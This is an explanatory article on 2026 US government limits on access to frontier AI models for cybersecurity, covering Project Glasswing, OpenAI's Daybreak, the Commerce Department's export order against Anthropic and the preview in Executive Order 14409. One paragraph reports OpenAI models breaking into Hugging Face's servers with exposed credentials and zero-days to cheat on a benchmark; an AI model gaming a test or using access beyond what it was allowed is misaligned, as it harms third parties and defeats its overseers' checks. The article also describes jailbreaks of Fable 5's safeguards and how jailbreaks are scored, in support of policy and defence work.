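# Government limits on access to frontier AI models for cybersecurity: exclusive access periods and staged release

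## Why governments began to limit access to AI models

In 2026 the United States government began to suspend, delay and ration access to the newest artificial intelligence (AI) models. It did so for cybersecurity reasons, because these models can find flaws in software and use them to break into computers, which until recently took years of specialist training. The limits applied to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and mainly to those of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had begun to ration access on its own initiative some weeks earlier.

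The companies and the government both based their choices on the argument that people who repair software should have the strongest model before people who attack it, because a repaired flaw is of little use to an attacker. How far this argument holds depends on how software gets repaired and how a model gets from the company that trains it to its users.

### Flaws, attacks and repairs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. In early 2026, an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenBSD is an operating system that runs firewalls and is known for being unusually secure. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely.

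A flaw does no harm until someone uses it. To do that, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. In the OpenBSD case, the exploit is whatever an attacker must send over the connection to crash the machine. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed the flaw with a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only the systems on which someone installs it, so a firewall whose owner never updates it remains as easy to crash as before. Specialists call a flaw a "zero-day" while the software's developers do not yet know about it.

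Attackers and defenders find flaws in the same way. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail and tests the guess by trying to make it fail. Defenders write exploits too, since a working exploit is good proof that a flaw is real and serious. The work differs only after the flaw is found, when an attacker needs one route into one target but a defender has to write a repair that breaks nothing else and get it onto every affected machine.

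Equal skill therefore does not necessarily benefit attackers and defenders equally. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Anthropic, however, expects the same abilities to give defenders a lasting advantage, partly because new software will contain fewer flaws from the start. They can both be right if the defenders' disadvantage is temporary, and limits on access make the most sense under that assumption.

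### How a model reaches its users

Staff at the company that trained a model use and test it before any customer does. In principle, the developer controls everything at this stage, including who logs in, which machines the model can reach and what is logged. OpenAI says it monitored everything GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) did, including its written-out reasoning, and that the model had to pass a behavioural evaluation before staff could use it.

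Models can still cause harm during a developer's internal use, which restrictions on customers do not prevent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a benchmark during internal testing. One model combined exposed credentials with zero-day vulnerabilities. Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it.

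The next route is through trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before the public can. The developer knows who they are, can watch what they do and can close their accounts. It can therefore loosen its safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. Penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, need a model that will discuss how to break in. Anthropic therefore runs a verification programme for security professionals, which since October has had three tiers of access and weaker blocking. But the developer has less control over what happens at the partner's end. Unauthorised parties reportedly gained access to restricted models in 2026, and Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, counts this among the reasons for the government's stricter position in June.

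At general availability, any customer may use the model. The developer no longer knows most of its users, but because they reach the model through a service, it can still refuse requests, monitor conversations, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts that it judges risky. The main weakness is that users can jailbreak a model, which means getting it to do what its safeguards should block. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still let through about one attempt in twelve, and users can try again after a refusal.

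Finally, a developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. Users can easily remove its safeguards. In an analysis summarised in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. A limit on closed models therefore delays wider access to their capabilities, but whoever imposes the limit does not control the length of the delay.

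### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model's existence had already leaked at the end of March, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). Anthropic reported that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

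Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model publicly. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. All of them were to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws and fix them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

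Anthropic limited access because it expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, including some less interested in deploying them safely, and it wanted time for repairs before then. Wider release would depend on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to test these safeguards first on a less capable model.

Forrest, a partner at a New York law firm, calls the decision to withhold a model on such grounds a first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, disputes this. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the danger of disinformation, and RUSI sees Glasswing as consolidating a business model that was already familiar. RUSI has the stronger case on the form of the release, but the grounds had changed. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about what later versions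 might do, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws that maintainers had since confirmed by patching them.

Some observers thought the whole affair was publicity. In June the research group Epoch AI set out the sceptics' main argument, which was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch had led to no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the claim that Mythos Preview was unique. It weakens the case for caution less, because Anthropic had predicted that a second model would have the same skills.

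By then OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak, which it presented on 11 May. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5 for general purposes; a version with "Trusted Access for Cyber" for most defensive work, such as code review and malware analysis; and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on a client's systems. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks took part in both companies' programmes. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gave a rationale very close to Anthropic's, that trusted defenders should have the technology before attackers use it at scale.

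The White House reached a similar conclusion. It had pursued deregulation until that spring, and Ferren, who formerly worked on military cyber strategy at the Department of Defense, credits Mythos with the change. Officials came to believe that American companies and agencies had a limited time to repair as many flaws as possible before adversaries had comparable models. The government at first supported the companies' restricted programmes, and within two months it was also imposing restrictions on the companies.

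### What the models can do now

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must work through alone. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

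The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that range in April, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had passed it before, according to The Decoder.

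The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weak route planted by the testers for the model to find.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours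 and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Both models went beyond known techniques, formed and tested hypotheses about the network, and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The conditions were generous to the attacker in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

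- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began with a foothold, so the test measured movement inside a network better than it measured breaking in.
- Automated security controls were running, but no human defenders were watching or responding. The result says nothing about whether a model could escape notice.
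- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. That meant less to navigate, though also fewer ways in.

The models had no internet access. The institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a customer of the public version would not get this performance. The result still matters a good deal for decisions about access, because it is closer to what a vetted partner with relaxed safeguards, a successful jailbreaker or a thief who copied the weights could achieve. It also supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top level of its risk framework. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems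 without human help, or that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence that the models meet the second condition.

### Restraint, request and order

An exclusivity window is a limited period in which only the government or chosen organisations may use a model. Staged release means opening a model to successively larger groups of users, with a condition or a date between stages. The two often go together, because each early stage is an exclusivity window for the users it includes. These windows vary widely in length. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the public Claude Fable 5, a more heavily guarded model from the same family. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to reach all paying ChatGPT users within days.

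Either term can apply whether a company or a government made the decision. In Glasswing, Anthropic chose to hold the model back and could have changed its mind. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI could lawfully have refused. Executive Order 14409, the 2 June order on frontier models, gave officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). Anthropic had no such choice on 12 June, when the Commerce Department suspended foreigners' access to two of its models using an export-control directive, an order that forbids giving a technology to foreign nationals without a licence.

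Customers may not be able to tell these cases apart, since the model is unavailable in each of them. The line between a request and an order is also less clear in practice than in law. RUSI points out that a government able to issue the June directive can order companies to provide what it now invites them to offer. By July the press was describing the request as control. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that power was shifting from the companies to the government. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Outsiders could not easily check this, because the White House finalised its framework for testing models in August without publishing it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In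 mid-October Conner (2026) was still waiting for the text and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **11 May:** OpenAI presents Daybreak.
- **2 June:** The White House issues Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary government preview of the most cyber-capable models.
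- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all customers.
- **Late June:** The administration asks OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.
- **Mid-July:** The White House launches a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software vulnerabilities.
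- **August:** The White House finalises its testing framework and keeps it unpublished.
- **3 September:** OpenAI begins the staged release of GPT-6 Astra.
- **1 December:** The UK AI Security Institute publishes the Zero Energy results.

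## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

The Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let foreigners use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners received it. By late Friday, 12 June, Anthropic had switched both off for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

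*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had tested Fable 5 with officials before the release and had their approval to deploy it. The new development in those three days was a report from Amazon.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also supplies it with computing power. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of Amazon's role. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a call with White House officials that had been planned for another matter. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was handling the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy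 told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day. He also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including other companies', but that wider concern had no visible effect on what followed.

On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Accounts differ on what the 90 minutes were for. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) treats them as the time allowed to comply with the export order. But a source close to Anthropic, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), says officials set the deadline in the first phone call, when they demanded, without giving technical details, that Anthropic take Fable 5 down. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the order. Most likely, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model itself and then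 received an order with no grace period. The letter came at 5:21 pm Washington time, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg obtained, "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or re-exporting the two models or transferring them within the country. The rule covered every destination abroad and every foreign national anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

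Lutnick acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to control exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The regulations are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually imposes a new control by publishing a rule, but Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone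 through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. A section of the 2018 act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

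The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule makes sense for blueprints, because an engineer who has studied one can go home and build the product, but Lutnick applied it to the use of a chatbot. Under his reading, giving a Canadian on a work visa access to Fable 5 in San Francisco was an export to Canada. US permanent residents count as US persons and could have gone on using the models.

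### Why a rule about nationality became a shutdown

The order technically let Americans keep their access, but Anthropic did not know which of its users were American. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that cloud customers sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality. Anyone can also disguise their location with a commercial virtual private network. Knowing users' locations would not have helped much anyway, since the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

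Many people use Anthropic's models without logging in to Anthropic, because companies build the models into their own tools through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns clients that a coding environment or a sales platform could pass a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without anyone noticing. Anthropic would see only the company's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

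That is hard to dispute for Fable 5 but less obvious for Mythos 5, whose users were a limited number of organisations that Anthropic knew by name. Those organisations could in principle have listed their American staff, though hardly by Friday night, and Anthropic would still have had to lock out its own foreign researchers. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these researchers might include the people needed to repair the safeguards.

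The next such order might leave Americans connected. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. With this data, a company can cut off only foreigners, so a nationality order would cause Washington much less trouble at home. Foreigners could still get the model's answers through Americans, which R Street Institute notes the June directive did nothing to prevent.

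### The government's reasons

The only reason Lutnick gave in the letter was the legal one, that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. He did not explain how, or why these two models in particular. Over the following days, officials gave several different reasons, mostly anonymously.

The order followed a jailbreak. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

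Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. Sacks said Amodei had called the jailbreak no serious risk and refused to fix it, and a senior official spoke of "recklessness". People close to Anthropic deny any refusal and say the company had received no details to act on. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei could be reached. The official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic says there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

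A third group of reasons concerned who already had Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order rested partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Albergotti could not establish which group or how. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls. The White House had, however, objected earlier to one of Anthropic's partners. The administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company over alleged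 ties to China, that Anthropic did so immediately, and that nobody threatened export controls at that point. SK Telecom denies the ties. It has seven employees in China, though affiliates of its parent group have large holdings there.

Restrictions on access had also failed once before. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls. This suggests the jailbreak set off an order that parts of the government already wanted.

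Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. The official was making the defenders-first argument, with the government as the defender that needed time.

Kessler later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. The department has not published any such assessment. Anthropic says CAISI researchers have tested both the original and replacement safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

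A rule based on nationality fits few of these worries. If a jailbroken Fable 5 was dangerous, it was also dangerous in the hands of American criminals, whom the order did not cover. If the concern was an unreliable Glasswing partner, the SK Telecom case had just shown that a request was enough to address it. Commerce used foreign nationality as the test because it was working with export law, which concerns foreigners.

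### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Testers from the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding set a standard that would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and open procedure.

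Anthropic gave a more precise account on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company's first statement had not mentioned exploit code. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

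Security professionals mostly took Anthropic's side. Around 80 of them signed an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, within two days. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the letter's main argument, that the models are "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories added that the order had taken the best tools from defenders.

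### Does equal capability elsewhere defeat the case?

An order like this reduces risk only as much as it limits what attackers can do. If they can immediately get the same help from GPT-5.5, taking Fable 5 offline doesn't hinder them but does considerable harm to everyone else. Anthropic's tests support this argument well for the flaws in Amazon's report, and no official has published anything that contradicts the results.

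But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the same bypass could have unlocked harder tasks that GPT-5.5 could not do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos, while officials said it exposed all of Mythos's abilities. A few easy flaws found through a bypass are consistent with either account, so settling the question would have required trying the technique on difficult targets. If the government did this before 12 June, it has not released the results, and a recall on this scale needed better support.

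The reply is also a weak defense of Mythos 5. Partners did not need to jailbreak that model, because Anthropic had deliberately loosened its safeguards for them. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, which is hard to reconcile with the open letter's "not uniquely good". The relevant worry for Mythos 5 was always who held the accounts. The government had a stronger argument there, but it supported checking the partner list rather than cutting off all the partners at once.

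If several models were equally dangerous, that could also be a reason to restrict all of them. The government had no plans to do so, according to Rozenshtein, which weakens the official case. An order against one of several suppliers does little for security, and it raises the suspicion that officials were retaliating against a company the Pentagon had already blacklisted. Sacks denied that the earlier dispute played any part.

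### How strong safeguards have to be

According to press accounts during the talks, officials asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can supply these. Anthropic said so when it launched Fable 5, and many AI security experts agree. OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest this. Anthropic was right that a rule of zero jailbreaks would stop every release. Some narrow jailbreaks can still be unacceptable, and it is difficult to say which ones.

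Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks harmful. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore only get the model to do routine security work that would have been safe to allow. Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. More serious jailbreaks unlock one harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

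Anthropic also proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

The Amazon finding scores close to zero on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials disputed the second. These criteria are a better basis for a decision than whether a jailbreak exists, but the proposal sets no score for triggering a recall. The companies drafting it would also be scoring their own products, so a regulator would need to run the tests itself.

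### The return, in two steps

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Two days later the talks had stalled and the controls were still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. Lutnick first eased the controls on Friday 26 June, in a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5.

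The letter removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. For the listed organisations, this solved the hardest practical problem of the first order, which was how to handle foreigners inside approved companies. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cited a source who said the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the ban on Fable 5 in place. For the next few days, approved organisations could use Mythos, which had weak safeguards, while the heavily guarded Fable 5 remained unavailable. That is reasonable if who uses a model matters more than how well guarded the model is. On the day of the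 letter, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Anthropic says that all the controls were lifted on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. It had trained a new classifier, with the government's help, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes the model refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go instead to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore improves security only if the technique could have done more than Amazon demonstrated.

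Anthropic also made promises about its behaviour:

- Designated officials get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic tells the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It sets up teams for joint research and provides computing power for government testing.
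- It works towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

In the letter ending the controls, which Reuters saw (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman), Lutnick tied the decision to commitments of this kind. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those commitments.

Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access to it. Lutnick had dropped the licence requirement for both models, so from 30 June Anthropic could legally restore access. But the company said it was still coordinating with the government on when the remaining Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could use the model again. No published rule required Anthropic to seek the government's agreement.

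### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lawyers doubted from the start that Commerce had the power it used. The main problem is that the deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person, and a user of Fable 5 receives neither. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown also cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote his letter. Under those opinions, remote use of cloud software is not an export.

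The government's best answer is probably distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to build a copy, access does give away some of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though experts can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The analogy works well for a single user with a few questions and less well for an organised campaign to copy a model, but Lutnick's order did not distinguish between them.

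Rozenshtein was more generous to the government and called its legal framework plausible. He thought weights were the clearest case of a controlled technology, but that controlling them would affect almost nobody except Anthropic's foreign employees. He suggested that the models' individual answers might qualify instead, since the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and such items could include tools for cyberattacks. He wrote this before the letter became public. The letter named the models themselves but no item that their answers would help to build, so his theory might justify a different order better than this one.

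The legal grounds also fit the order's scope poorly. The provision on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied worldwide, including to civilians such as a nurse in Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that fears of misuse by foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on them. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both cite the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems, since courts have treated published code as protected speech.

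No court has ruled on whether Commerce had the authority to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Anthropic never sued over the order. Commerce's authority is therefore as uncertain as it was in June, but a company facing a 90-minute deadline and criminal penalties can hardly wait for a court to rule. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers who stay outside the voluntary preview in Executive Order 14409 now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

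## Government preview and the choice of trusted partners

The voluntary preview that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Section 3 of the order covers which models the government wants to see early, how long it may have them and who gets them next. Trump left most of the detail to a framework, which the White House finished in August but did not publish.

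The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to build the system: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department has only an advisory role, which is a little odd because it had the experience. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Commerce's standards institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it major new models before and after release.

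### How a model becomes "covered"

Officials must develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that scores above a set threshold is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. Only cyber capabilities count, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers.

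A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, but it is unclear who answers. Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, designating each model, or both. The developer cannot work out the answer alone because the threshold is classified and officials share it only "as appropriate".

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a model may have seen the answers to a public benchmark during training. OpenAI worried about this when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. Knowing the approximate threshold would not help a developer cheat on the test, and it would let the developer plan its release around a preview. But publishing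 the threshold might show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA worries about.

### Thirty days before partners, not before the public

A developer may let officials use a covered model first, for at most 30 days, ahead of its planned release to "other trusted partners". The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before everyone else, so a developer could give it to the government for a month, then only to selected companies for three more, and still comply. Press reports often left out the partner stage. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), for example, described vetting for up to 30 days before public release.

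The word "other" means that the government is itself a trusted partner, and it has reasons to want these models besides checking them. On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The order leaves it to the framework to determine whether officials could use a previewed model for real work during the 30 days, such as searching their own networks for flaws. The framework is supposed to set terms for use, confidentiality and the protection of the developer's intellectual property.

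The 30 days were a compromise. A draft from May set 90 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a website that relays press reports the White House did not confirm. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump against the draft before he withdrew it. The same site describes the 90-day review as mandatory, which is the least certain part of its account. However, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be.

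### What the clause against licensing rules out

To reassure the industry, Trump ended section 3 with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, so a White House official overstated its effect when later telling Axios that the order bars any such requirement. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, and Commerce used one of them to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later.

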